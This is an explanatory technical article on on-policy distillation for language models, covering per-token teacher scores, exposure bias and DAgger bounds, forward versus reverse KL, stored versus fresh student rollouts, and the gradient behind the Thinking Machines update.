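# On-policy distillation: training a language model on a stronger model's score for every token it writes

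## Background: a student model, a teacher model and a score for every token

On-policy distillation trains one language model with the help of another, usually stronger one. The model in training, the student, writes its own answer to a question. The other model, the teacher, then scores every word in that answer. The score depends on how likely the teacher would have been to write that word at that point. Training makes the student more likely to write the words that scored well and less likely to write the ones that scored badly.

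Researchers proposed the method for language models in 2023, and it has since become a common part of post-training, the stages that follow a model's initial training on general text. One reason to use it is that a small model is cheaper to run than a large one and can run on a user's own machine. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* presents the method as a cheap way to make such a model good at a particular job. Developers also use it to combine the skills of several specialist models in one model. In *Lecture 7* of his course on post-training, Lambert cites DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash as examples of models that learned from several expert teachers.

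Lambert points out that "distillation" also has a looser everyday sense, which is training a weaker model on text that a stronger one wrote. On-policy distillation instead trains the student on its own text, using only the teacher's probabilities for that text and none of the teacher's answers.

### Tokens, probabilities and rollouts

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each token that could come next. Tokens are words or parts of words, and a model has a fixed vocabulary of them. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, use the example "So long and thanks for". A model might give "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08.

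To write an answer, the software repeatedly draws one token at random according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model on the longer text. If the draw gives "all", the next set of probabilities might be 0.77 for "the" and 0.17 for "your". The prompt plus everything written so far is called the prefix. Every probability the model produces depends on the prefix, so one different token early on can change all the later predictions. A complete answer sampled this way is called a rollout. The probabilities come from the model's parameters, the many numbers inside its network that training adjusts.

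Programs store these probabilities as logarithms. The probability of a long answer is the product of thousands of token probabilities, which can be too small for a computer to represent. Logarithms turn this product into a sum (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026, *N-gram Language Models*). The natural logarithm of 0.44 is about −0.82 and that of 0.77 is about −0.26. Their sum is −1.08, the logarithm of 0.34, which is the probability of writing "all the". A log-probability of zero means the token is certain, and more negative values mean it is less likely.

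Logarithms also make it easy to compare two models, because subtracting one log-probability from another gives the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities. The per-token score is the teacher's log-probability for a token minus the student's. If the teacher gives the token twice the probability that the student gave it, the score is 0.69, whether the probabilities are 2% and 1% or 80% and 40%. The score is positive when the teacher was more likely than the student to write the token, negative when it was less likely, and zero when both were equally likely to write it.

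### Three ways to train a student

Suppose a small model has to work out 4 + 3 × 5, which equals 19. It adds before multiplying and writes "4 + 3 = 7, and 7 × 5 = 35".

One remedy is to train the student to copy the teacher. The teacher answers many such questions, and the student learns to predict each token of those answers from the tokens before it. This is supervised fine-tuning on teacher text, and it is off-policy, meaning that the text comes from a source other than the current student. Every token provides a training signal, but only about how to continue the teacher's text. Training on "3 × 5 = 15, and 4 + 15 = 19" doesn't teach the student what to do once it has written "4 + 3 = 7". The same problem can arise even when the student makes no mistakes. In *On-Policy Distillation (OPD)*, a guide to the training library verl, Helwig imagines a student that tends to write algebraic proofs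 and a teacher that tends to write geometric ones. Copying teaches the student how geometric proofs work, but the student may keep writing algebraic ones.

In reinforcement learning the student writes the text itself, so the training is on-policy. A checker compares the final answer with the correct one and returns a single outcome reward for the whole rollout. Here 35 is wrong, so the update makes the entire rollout less likely, including the correct multiplication of 7 by 5. The student isn't told where it went wrong. Thinking Machines calls this feedback sparse because each rollout yields a fixed amount of information, however many tokens it contains.

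In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text, as in reinforcement learning, and the teacher's probabilities provide the feedback, as they can in copying. Thinking Machines compares the three methods to ways of learning chess. Reinforcement learning is like playing games without a coach and being told only who won. Copying is like watching a grandmaster play from positions a beginner will rarely reach. On-policy distillation is like having an expert grade each of your own moves, from blunder to brilliant.

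| Method | Who writes the training text | Feedback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Copying teacher answers | Teacher | On every token |
| Reinforcement learning with an outcome reward | Student | Once per answer |
| On-policy distillation | Student | On every token |

*A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) reserves "on-policy" for text sampled from the current student. Each update changes the student, so text sampled from an earlier version gradually becomes less like what the student would write now. Rescoring the old text gives fresh scores, but the student may no longer write that text.

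### One training step

The developer chooses a teacher that splits text into tokens the same way as the student. Otherwise the two models would assign probabilities to different units, and subtracting one probability from the other would be meaningless. Models from the same family usually split text the same way. In Helwig's example, a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters teaches one with 8 billion. In the standard method, training changes only the student's parameters.

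Each training step starts with the student answering a batch of questions. As it writes, the software records the probability that the student gave each token it chose.

The teacher then receives the question and the student's text together. Because the text already exists, the teacher's network can compute a probability for every token in a single pass, whereas writing an answer of the same length would take one pass per token. The smaller student model therefore does the slow work of generating text. The teacher can also score a partial answer, but an outcome reward requires the final result.

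The score for a token is the teacher's log probability minus the student's. In the arithmetic example, suppose the student gave "=" a probability of 0.40 after "4 + 3" (the numbers here are invented). Given the question, the teacher gives a multiplication sign a higher probability there and "=" only 0.02. The score for "=" is ln 0.02 − ln 0.40, or about −3. The next token is "7", and both models give it a probability close to 1 after "4 + 3 =", so its score is close to zero.

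Finally, the update adjusts the student's parameters to lower the probability of tokens with negative scores and raise that of tokens with positive ones, each in proportion to the size of its score. In this case, it would strongly lower the probability of "=" and barely change that of "7". The updated student then writes new answers, and the cycle repeats.

This is sampled-token scoring, which scores only the token the student wrote. Full-vocabulary scoring compares the two models on every token the student could have written there. With sampled-token scoring, a low score on "=" makes the student less likely to write "=" but doesn't show which token would be better. *Self-Specialized Teachers for Domain Post-Training* (2026) notes that the teacher's full set of probabilities also ranks the alternatives.

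### The argument for the method

Why should any of this make the student better at its task? The reasoning needs five premises.

1. A student should train on the prefixes it will itself reach.
2. A score on every token teaches more than one verdict on the answer.
3. A stronger teacher's predictions stay sound at those prefixes.
4. The tokens to which the teacher gives a low probability are the mistaken ones.
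5. Raising agreement with the teacher token by token makes whole answers better.

If all five hold, a student trained on its teacher's scores gets dense, accurate correction where it needs it, and its answers improve.

The first premise is based on how errors build up. When a student trained only on teacher text makes a small error, that error becomes part of the prefix. *Self-Specialized Teachers for Domain Post-Training* describes the error as a single plausible but wrong token. Training on the correct path then offers little guidance about what to write next, so another error becomes more likely. Longer answers give errors more chances to build up.

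Premise 2 is about the amount of feedback. A rollout of a thousand tokens gets one outcome reward, or a thousand scores if the teacher scores every token. The thousand scores are more useful than the single reward only if they are mostly right, since the outcome reward is coarse but based on a check of the answer. Premise 2 therefore depends on premises 3 and 4.

The fourth is easy to accept for the arithmetic example, where the teacher gives a low probability to the same token on which the student makes its error. It is less obvious for Helwig's two provers. If the student starts an algebraic proof, a teacher that favors geometry will give the opening tokens a low probability even though nothing is wrong with them. The score measures a difference between two models, which can come from an error but also from preference, wording or a second valid method.

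Premise 5 concerns the step from tokens to answers. In the version that Thinking Machines use, the training signal for each token is its own score and doesn't include its effect on what comes later. They call the measure of disagreement that the method reduces "unhackable", arguing that low disagreement always goes with behaviour that is desirable from the teacher's point of view. But behaviour that the teacher favours does not always succeed at the task. Song and Zheng report two theoretical counterexamples. In one, the teacher earns a higher average reward than the student, but an idealised step towards the teacher lowers the student's reward. In the other, an early choice causes disagreement only later, and token-by-token training attributes none of that disagreement to the choice. These counterexamples rule out a guarantee that training on token scores improves answers, but they don't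 show how often the problem occurs in real training.

### Why the third premise is the doubtful one

A student trained on the teacher's text must later continue its own text. On-policy training removes this mismatch between training and use by having the student write the training text, but the teacher must then make predictions about text it would never have written. *O$^2$PD* (2026) describes these student prefixes as off-policy for the teacher.

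Nothing in the procedure corrects for this. The student's rollouts determine which prefixes get scored, as Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observe in *Meet Students Where They Are*, but they don't improve the teacher's predictions on those prefixes. The teacher is also fixed, so it doesn't adapt to the student's writing during training. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) makes the same distinction between the student's role and the teacher's, and concludes that the teacher's reliability needs checking on the student's own text.

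The teacher can go wrong in at least two ways. It may predict badly because the prefix contains odd phrasing or a half-finished line of reasoning unlike anything in its training data. It may also predict well but still mislead the student, because a language model estimates what comes next in a text, and a mistake is often followed by its consequences. After "4 + 3 = 7, and", a strong model might go back and correct the error, but it might also give "7 × 5" a high probability. The student's next few tokens would then all score well while leading to a wrong answer.

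The chess comparison makes the method look better than it is. A chess engine can judge a beginner's position by searching ahead through possible moves, so the mistakes that led there hardly affect how well it judges. The teacher in on-policy distillation computes its probabilities in one pass, without searching ahead, from an input that includes the student's mistakes.

The theory behind the method includes the same condition. Song and Zheng trace the method to work on imitation learning, in which a program learns to act by copying an expert. Asking the expert about situations the learner has reached on its own limits the build-up of errors, but only when the expert can recover from the learner's mistakes. We can only assume that a language-model teacher has this ability until we test it. Benchmarks don't test it, because they give the teacher a clean question and let it write every step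 itself.

The premise may still hold. Strong models are trained on a great deal of text, including some errors and their corrections, so a student's prefix may not be so unusual for them. Developers can also make the two models more similar before distillation. Thinking Machines starts with students that have already been trained further on relevant text, which makes them more likely to write tokens the teacher could have written too.

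But the first and third premises are in tension. On-policy training can help a student most when its text differs greatly from the teacher's, because copying the teacher would leave it unprepared for its own prefixes. We also have the least reason to trust the teacher on those prefixes.

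## Why the student is trained on text it wrote itself

A student that learns from prefixes written by the teacher must later continue its own. This mismatch, usually called exposure bias, underlies premise 1. The argument for the premise comes from imitation learning, where the expert corresponds to the teacher and the learner to the student.

### How one mistake leads to others

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) considers a task with T steps. At each step the learner observes a state, chooses an action and incurs a loss between 0 and 1. For a language model, the state is the prefix and the action is the next token.

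Suppose a learner trained to copy an expert departs from the expert's choice with probability e per step on states the expert visits. After a departure, the learner may be in a state unlike any in its training data. The error rate e doesn't measure how the learner performs in such states, so in the worst case it incurs a loss of 1 at every remaining step. Over T steps, a mistake at the first step then adds T to the total loss, a mistake at the second adds T − 1, and so on. Summing these and multiplying by e gives an expected extra loss of about eT²/2. Ross and colleagues state the bound as eT².

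With e = 0.01 and T = 100, the bound is 100, so it doesn't rule out failure at every step. An exact calculation of this worst case shows that the learner gets through all 100 steps without a mistake only 37% of the time. On average, about 37 steps go wrong, rather than the one that a 1% error rate might suggest.

The alternative is to let the learner act and ask the expert what it would have done in each state the learner reaches. The error rate e is then measured on the learner's own states. If u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost when the expert takes over immediately afterwards, the bound becomes ueT.

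This can be shown by starting with the expert doing the whole task, then handing the steps to the learner one at a time, from first to last. At each newly handed-over step, the learner has made all the earlier choices, so its error rate is e on average. The expert makes all the later choices, so an error adds at most u to the cost. After T handovers, the learner is doing the whole task, and the total extra cost is at most ueT.

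With the same numbers, ueT equals u. If a mistake leads to at most two bad steps before the expert repairs it, the extra cost is at most 2. If the expert can't repair mistakes, u can be as large as 100, and the guarantee is no better than the one for copying. Ross and colleagues note that u stays small when the expert can return within a few steps to the kind of state it would normally have been in. The recovery condition discussed under premise 3 comes from this observation.

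The size of u also depends on what the penalty is for. If the penalty is for disagreeing with the teacher, u is at most 1, whether or not the teacher could still complete the task. If the penalty is only for a wrong final answer, u is the largest drop in the teacher's chance of success that one bad token can cause. The quadratic growth also disappears in that case, because the penalty for a wrong answer is 1 however many steps follow the mistake. The bound is then eT for copying and ueT for querying the teacher, so at equal error rates querying has the better bound only to the extent that the teacher can recover from a mistake.

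Ross and colleagues turned the idea into an algorithm called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. It trains a learner on the expert's runs, lets that learner act, records the expert's choice in every state the learner reached, and retrains on all the data collected so far. They tested it on steering a car in a racing game and on playing Super Mario Bros., where it outperformed earlier methods. Unlike strict on-policy distillation, DAgger keeps training on states that earlier versions of the learner visited.

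### From imitation learning to language models

In 2023 two groups applied this reasoning to language models. Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues introduced generalized knowledge distillation (GKD) in *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*. GKD has an adjustable setting, λ, which is the probability that the student writes the batch of answers used in a training step. Otherwise the batch comes from a fixed set of reference or teacher answers. Setting λ to 0 gives ordinary distillation on a fixed dataset, and setting it to 1 makes training fully on-policy.

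GKD uses full-vocabulary scoring, and the developer can choose how to measure the difference between the two models. Reverse KL averages over the tokens the student would write, forward KL averages over the tokens the teacher would write, and GKD also allows measures in between. The update changes the student's predictions at each prefix but treats the text as fixed, so it doesn't account for how different predictions would have led to different prefixes.

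The experiments used T5 models, with a teacher of about 3 billion parameters and students of 77 million to 800 million. All the students had already undergone supervised fine-tuning, because the teacher's feedback helps little when the student's text is too poor. Averaged over student sizes, on-policy GKD improved the students 2.1 times as much as standard distillation methods on summarization, 1.7 times as much on translation and 1.9 times as much on grade-school arithmetic. For summarization, on-policy training on 5% of the articles, without any reference summaries, beat ordinary distillation on the full dataset with its summaries. On the arithmetic problems, accuracy generally rose with the share of student-written text once that share was above a quarter. The best divergence varied by task.

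These results support premise 1 well, though the tasks were fairly easy. Summaries, translated sentences and solutions to school problems are short compared with the thousands of tokens in a modern reasoning model's answer, so the students had little room to drift.

*MiniLLM* (Gu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) focuses more on the choice of divergence. A small student can't reproduce everything a large teacher might write. Forward KL trains it to cover all of that anyway, so it gives substantial probability to text the teacher would almost never produce. MiniLLM instead minimizes reverse KL over whole answers, which lets the student put most of its probability on the teacher's most likely answers and leave out the rest.

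MiniLLM works with whole answers, so its update also accounts for how a token affects what follows. If writing "=" after "4 + 3" causes disagreement ten tokens later, part of the penalty goes to the "=". Including these later effects makes the updates noisier. *Iterative Layer-wise Distillation for Efficient Compression of Large Language Models* (Kovalev and Tikhomirov, 2025) lists three techniques that stabilize the training: handling the immediate token separately from later ones, mixing the teacher into the sampling, and correcting for answer length. Agarwal and colleagues argue that GKD is simpler and more stable because it leaves out the effect on later text. The Thinking Machines recipe combines MiniLLM's reverse KL with GKD's separate score for each token.

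### When copying the expert is enough

The eT² bound is a worst case, and later theory suggests that it overstates the error from copying. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster and colleagues, 2024) gives the main result, which *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) restates. Behavior cloning is supervised training on an expert's demonstrations. Suppose the learner can represent the expert exactly, and training picks the policy that makes n complete demonstrations most likely. The distance between the learner's distribution over complete runs and the expert's then shrinks in proportion to log(N)/n, where N is the number of policies the learner could represent, and the number of steps doesn't appear in this rate. If the total reward for a run is also bounded, as when an answer is either right or wrong, longer tasks need no more demonstrations, and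 in the worst case querying the expert interactively gives no improvement.

This is compatible with the DAgger bound, which takes the error rate per step as given. A longer demonstration contains more examples, so the error rate per step can fall as the task gets longer if the same network makes the prediction at every step.

On-policy distillation still often beats copying in practice, possibly because the theorem's assumption fails, since a small student usually can't represent a large teacher. But Sriraman and colleagues observe that on-policy distillation also does better when the two models share an architecture and differ only in the teacher's reinforcement learning. They propose that the teacher makes the ideal choice with probability 1 − η at each step and a random one with probability η, and that the student should match the ideal expert rather than the noisy teacher.

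Under this assumption, the number of demonstrations needed for copying can grow as (1 − η) to the power −(T + 2). With 1% noise, this factor is about 3 for a 100-step task and about 24,000 for a 1,000-step task. A 1,000-step demonstration has roughly one chance in 23,000 of containing no noise, and after one random choice, the rest of it continues from a point the ideal expert might not have reached. If the student writes the text and the teacher only labels each step with what it would do there, a random choice corrupts the feedback for that step alone. The number of interactions needed then grows at most as T².

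The experiments only partly support this defense. In one, small models added 31 numbers modulo 7, writing out the intermediate sums. With a clean teacher, most methods worked and students learned fastest by copying, as Foster's theorem predicts. With a teacher that made errors on 20% of tokens, students learned nothing from copying or from standard on-policy distillation with either forward or reverse KL. Only the paper's own variant, in which the student always writes its most likely token instead of sampling, reached perfect accuracy. On grade-school word problems with a teacher made so random that it scored 0%, students learned only with the reverse-KL version of that variant.

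The failure in the addition task bears on premise 3. Sriraman and colleagues set up the noisy teacher so that its output was entirely random after any error. Their main theorems, however, assume that the noise level stays the same whatever the student writes. If a teacher instead gets worse after the student makes a mistake, a student that samples its text will often learn from bad feedback. That would explain why writing only the most likely tokens helped, since the student then makes fewer errors.

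### Separating the text from the divergence

Standard on-policy distillation differs from copying in two ways. The student writes the text instead of the teacher, and the loss is reverse KL, whereas copying corresponds to forward KL. Comparing the two methods therefore doesn't show which difference caused a gain.

Zhao, Xin and colleagues (2026) tested all four combinations in *Decoupling KL and Trajectories*. They trained a Qwen3 student with 0.6 billion parameters on mathematics, using teachers with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters, and limited the training text to 128 or 4,096 tokens per answer. With the 4-billion-parameter teacher, the students reached the following accuracy on MATH500, a set of competition problems:

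| Text written by | Divergence | 128-token training | 4,096-token training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Student | Forward KL | 34.3% | 46.4% |
| Student | Reverse KL | 42.7% | 47.4% |
| Teacher | Forward KL | 37.7% | 42.1% |
| Teacher | Reverse KL | 41.3% | 43.5% |

In short training, the choice of divergence mattered more than the source of the text, and the teacher's text was better with forward KL. In long training, the student's text was better with both divergences. Across all benchmarks and both teachers, the two sources were nearly tied at 128 tokens, but the student's text led by 3.55 percentage points at 4,096. Exposure bias would produce an advantage that grows with length, so this is some of the clearest evidence for premise 1.

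The advantage isn't large, though, and it takes more computation. The comparison gives each method the same number of training steps. Teacher text and probabilities can be loaded from storage, and in the 128-token setting, students trained on this stored data reached about 38–40% on MATH500 with much less computation than students that wrote their own text.

*Fast and Effective On-policy Distillation from Reasoning Prefixes* (2026), which covers training on only the beginnings of answers, reports a stronger effect from the source of the text. Student text with reverse KL gave the best and most stable results, and student text with forward KL also improved on the starting model. Text from a fixed dataset helped slightly with reverse KL and often hurt with forward KL. The two studies differ on how much the source of the text matters when training covers only short stretches, but both support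 using student text with reverse KL for accuracy.

Students trained by on-policy distillation often write with less variety, but training on their own text is not the cause. *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026) used the same kind of experiment, varying the text and the divergence independently, and measured entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many tokens. Reverse KL lowered entropy and forward KL raised it, regardless of who wrote the text. On-policy text raised entropy slightly, an effect two to three times smaller than that of the divergence. Zhao, Xin and colleagues also found that the divergence largely determines entropy.

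### Text from an earlier student

Having the student write new text for every update, and the teacher score it, is expensive. Several groups have tested whether it is necessary.

In *Lightning OPD* (Wu, Han and Cai, 2026), the student answers all the prompts once before distillation begins. The teacher scores these answers once, and training then uses the teacher's stored values. The score for each token still changes during training, because the software recalculates the student's half of it at every step. On mathematics and coding, the results were comparable to those of standard on-policy distillation, and training a student with 8 billion parameters took 30 GPU-hours instead of 120. The method was reliable only if the same teacher had written the text for the student's earlier fine-tuning. Wu, Han and Cai argue that the method works because distillation changes the student only a little,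 so the old answers remain close to what it would write now.

Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2026) go further in *When Do We Need On-Policy Distillation?*, finding that stored text is often better than fresh text. Their method, Semi-OPD, also stores answers from the initial student, but starts from a student with ordinary instruction training and skips the fine-tuning on teacher text. It beat training on fresh text in 14 of 17 student-teacher pairs. In one pair, a 4-billion-parameter student rose from 18.3% to 57.4% on competition mathematics with stored text and to 44.9% with fresh text. Some of that gap came from answer length, since the fresh answers could run to 16,384 tokens. When both methods had a limit of 4,096 tokens, the student trained on stored text scored 4.2 points higher.

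Stored text tended to help most when the two models were least alike. Zhao, Fu and colleagues measured similarity by top-k overlap, the share of the 64 most likely next tokens that the models had in common. This overlap had a correlation of −0.73 with the advantage of stored text. The two methods tied in the pair with the highest overlap, 89%.

Their explanation is that on-policy training can lead the student away from the teacher. In poorly matched pairs, the student's answers grow longer during training, and the late parts become less and less like what the teacher would write. *O$^2$PD* supports this with a test in which the teacher solved fewer problems the longer the student prefix it had to continue. The initial student's answers are usually shorter, so they stay closer to text the teacher would write. In line with this, raising the length limit on fresh answers hurt a low-overlap pair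 and helped a high-overlap one.

When Zhao, Fu and colleagues replaced the stored student answers with stored teacher answers and kept everything else the same, accuracy fell in both pairs they tried. This supports a weaker version of premise 1, in which the text should come from the student but not necessarily from its latest version. The early student must already be competent, though. When the student had no instruction training, its stored answers were too poor and fresh text worked better.

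The ranking also depends on how long the trained student's answers may be. *Teaching a Moving Student* (2026) compares fresh and initial text for a student with 0.6 billion parameters and two different teachers. With a limit of about 16,000 tokens per answer, students trained on fresh text were more accurate. At about 32,000 tokens, students trained on initial text were ahead by 4.4 points with one teacher and 2.1 with the other. The students trained on initial text wrote much longer answers, and a lower limit would have cut off many of them before the result. The main Semi-OPD evaluations all allowed at least 32,000 tokens, so some of that method's lead might disappear under a tighter limit.

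Text the student wrote earlier can also be useful after training on fresh text. After 40 updates on fresh text, the student in *Teaching a Moving Student* had become less likely to write 99% of the prefixes sampled from its initial answers. Its average reverse KL from the teacher on those prefixes had fallen from 0.77 to only 0.45, so it still had more to learn from the teacher there. Twenty more updates on the initial answers brought accuracy to 29.4% at the longer limit, against 26.5% for twenty more updates on fresh text. A stored set of recent answers gave only 26.2%, so holding the text fixed doesn't explain the benefit. This gives some support to DAgger's practice of keeping data from every earlier learner.

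Stored text failed most clearly on a different kind of task, answering questions by searching for documents over several turns. In *Rethinking Offline On-Policy Distillation*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter student on this task, using two teachers and scoring it from 0 to 100. Compared with the student before distillation, standard on-policy distillation raised the average score by 1.8 points with one teacher and 3.2 with the other. Lightning OPD, which uses stored text, lowered it by 3.3 and 3.1.

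They trace a possible cause to what each method stores. Lightning OPD keeps only the teacher's probability for the token the student wrote at each position. As with any sampled-token score, lowering that token's probability doesn't show which other token should become more likely. This problem tends to correct itself when the student trains on fresh text, because a student that moves the probability to another bad token will eventually write that token and get a low score for it. That correction never happens with fixed text. In the search experiments, the student's probabilities became more evenly spread and moved further from the teacher's.

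Sun and colleagues then stored both models' probabilities for a set of likely tokens at selected positions, and trained with forward KL towards a blend of the two. On the same kind of stored text, the student now scored 50.5 and 49.5 with the two teachers, while standard on-policy distillation scored 49.6 and 48.4 and took about ten times as much GPU time. They also changed the divergence and the target, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the extra tokens, but it shows that the old text was still good enough to learn from.

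## How the teacher's score is computed and turned into an update

Training uses the teacher's probabilities for the student's text to update the student's parameters, whether that text is newly generated or stored. The calculation starts at a single prefix, where each model assigns a probability to every possible next token.

### Measuring disagreement at one prefix

Write p(v) for the student's probability of token v at that prefix and q(v) for the teacher's. In this notation, the per-token score is:

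score(v) = ln q(v) − ln p(v)

Reverse KL and forward KL both average this difference over the vocabulary, with opposite signs and different weights:

reverse KL = Σ p(v) × [ln p(v) − ln q(v)]

forward KL = Σ q(v) × [ln q(v) − ln p(v)]

Reverse KL and forward KL are both zero if the two lists are identical and positive otherwise. *AsyncOPD* (2026) calls reverse KL student-weighted and forward KL teacher-weighted.

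Suppose the vocabulary has only three tokens:

| Token | Student | Teacher | Score | Part of reverse KL | Part of forward KL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.60 | 0.10 | −1.79 | +1.075 | −0.179 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.85 | +1.04 | −0.312 | +0.885 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.05 | −0.69 | +0.069 | −0.035 |
| Total | 1 | 1 | | 0.83 | 0.67 |

The reverse KL comes almost entirely from A, which the student writes too often, while the forward KL comes from B, which it writes too rarely.

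The contrast is sharper when one model gives a token almost no probability. If the student gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.0001, that token adds 4.3 to reverse KL and almost nothing to forward KL. Swapping the two probabilities swaps these amounts. So reverse KL mainly trains the student to stop writing tokens the teacher is unlikely to write, and forward KL mainly trains it to give probability to tokens the teacher is likely to write.

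The measures in between that Agarwal and colleagues allow in GKD are generalized Jensen-Shannon divergences. They compare each model with a mixture of the two, m(v) = β × q(v) + (1 − β) × p(v):

JSD(β) = β × Σ q(v) × ln[q(v)/m(v)] + (1 − β) × Σ p(v) × ln[p(v)/m(v)]

The mixture contains a share of both models, so neither ratio can become very large. With β = 0.5, the divergence is 0.17 in the three-token example and cannot exceed 0.69. It also treats a token the same whether the teacher or the student gives it almost no probability. The gradients resemble those of forward KL when β is close to 0 and those of reverse KL when β is close to 1.

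Agarwal and colleagues used JSD(0.1) for their main translation results and forward KL for summarization and arithmetic. When they moved from forward towards reverse KL on summarization, the student's summaries became less varied but often better, especially when sampling was very random. Less random sampling narrowed the differences in quality between the divergences.

### The Thinking Machines algorithm

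Thinking Machines built their October 2025 version on a program for ordinary reinforcement learning. The student writes answers to each prompt (four in the mathematics experiments), and the program scores every token by subtracting the student's stored ln p from the teacher's ln q. It then passes each score to the reinforcement-learning update as that token's advantage.

A token's advantage is the number that sets how strongly the update raises or lowers that token's probability. Each token has its own advantage here, whereas with an outcome reward all the tokens in an answer typically share one. The update multiplies the advantage by an importance weight, which is the token's current probability divided by its probability when the student wrote it. This weight starts at 1 and corrects for changes in the student if the program makes several updates with the same answers.

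Many reinforcement-learning programs already compare the student with a frozen earlier copy of itself to keep it from changing too much. Thinking Machines point out that replacing that copy with the teacher can take one line of code.

In reinforcement learning, an advantage usually also includes rewards that arrive after the action, multiplied by a discount factor for each step of delay. Thinking Machines set this factor to zero, so a token's advantage is only its own score. They describe a positive factor as more mathematically correct but found that it didn't improve performance.

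### Why the update lowers reverse KL

A change in the student's parameters affects reverse KL at a fixed prefix in two ways. It changes the weights p(v), and it changes the term ln p(v) inside the brackets. Write ∇ for the gradient, the rate of change with respect to each parameter. The second effect adds up to

Σ p(v) × ∇ln p(v) = Σ ∇p(v) = 0

because the probabilities always sum to 1. That leaves the first effect. Since ∇p(v) = p(v) × ∇ln p(v), the gradient is

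∇(reverse KL) = Σ p(v) × [ln p(v) − ln q(v)] × ∇ln p(v) = −Σ p(v) × score(v) × ∇ln p(v)

The last sum is an average over tokens drawn from the student. The algorithm moves the parameters along score(v) × ∇ln p(v) for the one token v the student wrote. The average of this move over all the tokens the student might have written points opposite to the gradient of reverse KL, so a small enough step in that average direction lowers it.

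The program treats the score as a fixed number even though it depends on the student's parameters. *On-policy Distillation with Verifiable Reward* (2026) notes that this still gives the exact gradient. Directly differentiating the negative score as a loss would not work, because the gradient for a written token would be just ∇ln p(v), which averages to zero. *A Token-Level Analysis of Sampled-Token Reverse-KL On-Policy Distillation* (2026) instead directly differentiates half the squared score, which gives the same update.

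The three-token example shows both the average and the noise around it. A network produces a raw number for each token, called a logit, and a formula called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Suppose the three logits are the only parameters and the step size is 1. The update then depends on which token the student happens to write:

| Token written | How often | Change in A's logit | Change in B's logit | Change in C's logit |
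| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 60% | −0.72 | +0.54 | +0.18 |
| B | 30% | −0.62 | +0.73 | −0.10 |
| C | 10% | +0.42 | +0.21 | −0.62 |
| Average | | −0.58 | +0.56 | +0.01 |

The average step moves the student's probabilities for A, B and C from 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 to about 0.350, 0.545 and 0.105, and reverse KL falls from 0.83 to 0.27. C's logit rises slightly even though its score is negative, because that score, −0.69, is higher than the student's average of −0.83 at this prefix. But one time in ten the student writes C, and the update then raises A's probability, which should fall the most.

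This result holds for one prefix at a time. The same parameters determine the student's predictions at every prefix, so a step that helps at one can hurt at another. The updated student may also generate new prefixes where its predictions differ more from the teacher's.

### Credit for later disagreement

MiniLLM's update, unlike the Thinking Machines update, also counts a token's effect on later text. In Song and Zheng's description, a token's advantage becomes its own score plus all the later scores in the answer. Earlier tokens' scores drop out because they are already fixed when the student draws the token, and a constant times ∇ln p(v) averages to zero (Fu, Huang and colleagues, 2026, *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation*).

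A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 connects the two approaches:

advantage = score₀ + γ × score₁ + γ² × score₂ + …

Here score₀ is the token's own score, score₁ is the next token's score, and so on. Thinking Machines use γ = 0, and MiniLLM's objective corresponds to γ = 1. γOPD, a method that Song and Zheng describe, allows values in between. Suppose a token scores −0.1 and leads to a score of −3 ten tokens later, with scores of 0 in between. Its advantage is −0.1 when γ is 0, about −1.15 when γ is 0.9, and −3.1 when γ is 1.

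If the student can copy a single teacher exactly, the teacher's own probabilities are the optimum for both objectives. The two optima can differ when an exact copy is impossible. *Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation* (2026) analyzes this for several teachers that disagree. Under whole-answer reverse KL, the best compromise gives extra weight to tokens after which the teachers largely agree. Matching the teachers one token at a time does not add this weight.

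Fu and colleagues calculate how much noise can come from counting later scores, assuming a maximum size for each score and each ∇ln p(v). For an answer of T tokens, the local update is a sum of T bounded terms, so its variance grows at most as T². The whole-answer update multiplies a sum of T scores by a sum of T gradients, so its variance grows at most as T⁴. Lengthening the answer from 100 tokens to 1,000 multiplies the first bound by 100 and the second by 10,000. Actual variance may grow more slowly than these worst-case bounds.

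They also ran a small experiment in which a network with about 4,000 parameters learned to move a point along a line to one of two targets, with a separate teacher for each target. Students trained with γ = 0 consistently moved the point towards the targets. With γ = 1, the point often drifted away and settled somewhere else. In several runs, the gradient variance was at least ten times higher at γ = 0.75 or 1 than at smaller values.

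Experiments with language models haven't settled which value of γ is best. Song and Zheng report that in tests of γOPD without an outcome reward, γ = 1 produced much larger gradients and a rapid loss of variety in the student's text, while an intermediate value worked better. Any fixed γ below 1 keeps the variance of the advantage from growing with the length of the answer, provided the scores don't become more variable. But when γ is 0.9, a score 50 tokens ahead counts for about half a percent of its value, so the update still fails to account for a mistake whose consequences appear a page later.

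### How many tokens to compare

At each position, sampled-token scoring needs one number from the teacher, while full-vocabulary scoring needs one for every token in the vocabulary, about 150,000 for Qwen3 models. For a 16,000-token answer, full-vocabulary scoring needs 2.4 billion numbers each from the teacher and the student. *Muted Distillation* (2026) uses sampled-token scoring because the full comparison doesn't fit in memory during gradient computation.

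In return, full-vocabulary scoring removes the noise from drawing one token. In the three-token example, every update would equal the average row of the table. The prefixes are still random, because they depend on what the student has written so far.

Top-k scoring is a compromise that compares the models on only the k tokens most likely under one of them. It usually rescales each model's probabilities for these tokens so that they sum to 1. *Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails* (2026) uses 16 tokens and *Compatibility Matters* (2026) uses 8. This method again avoids noise from the draw, but the update is biased: its average differs from the true gradient.

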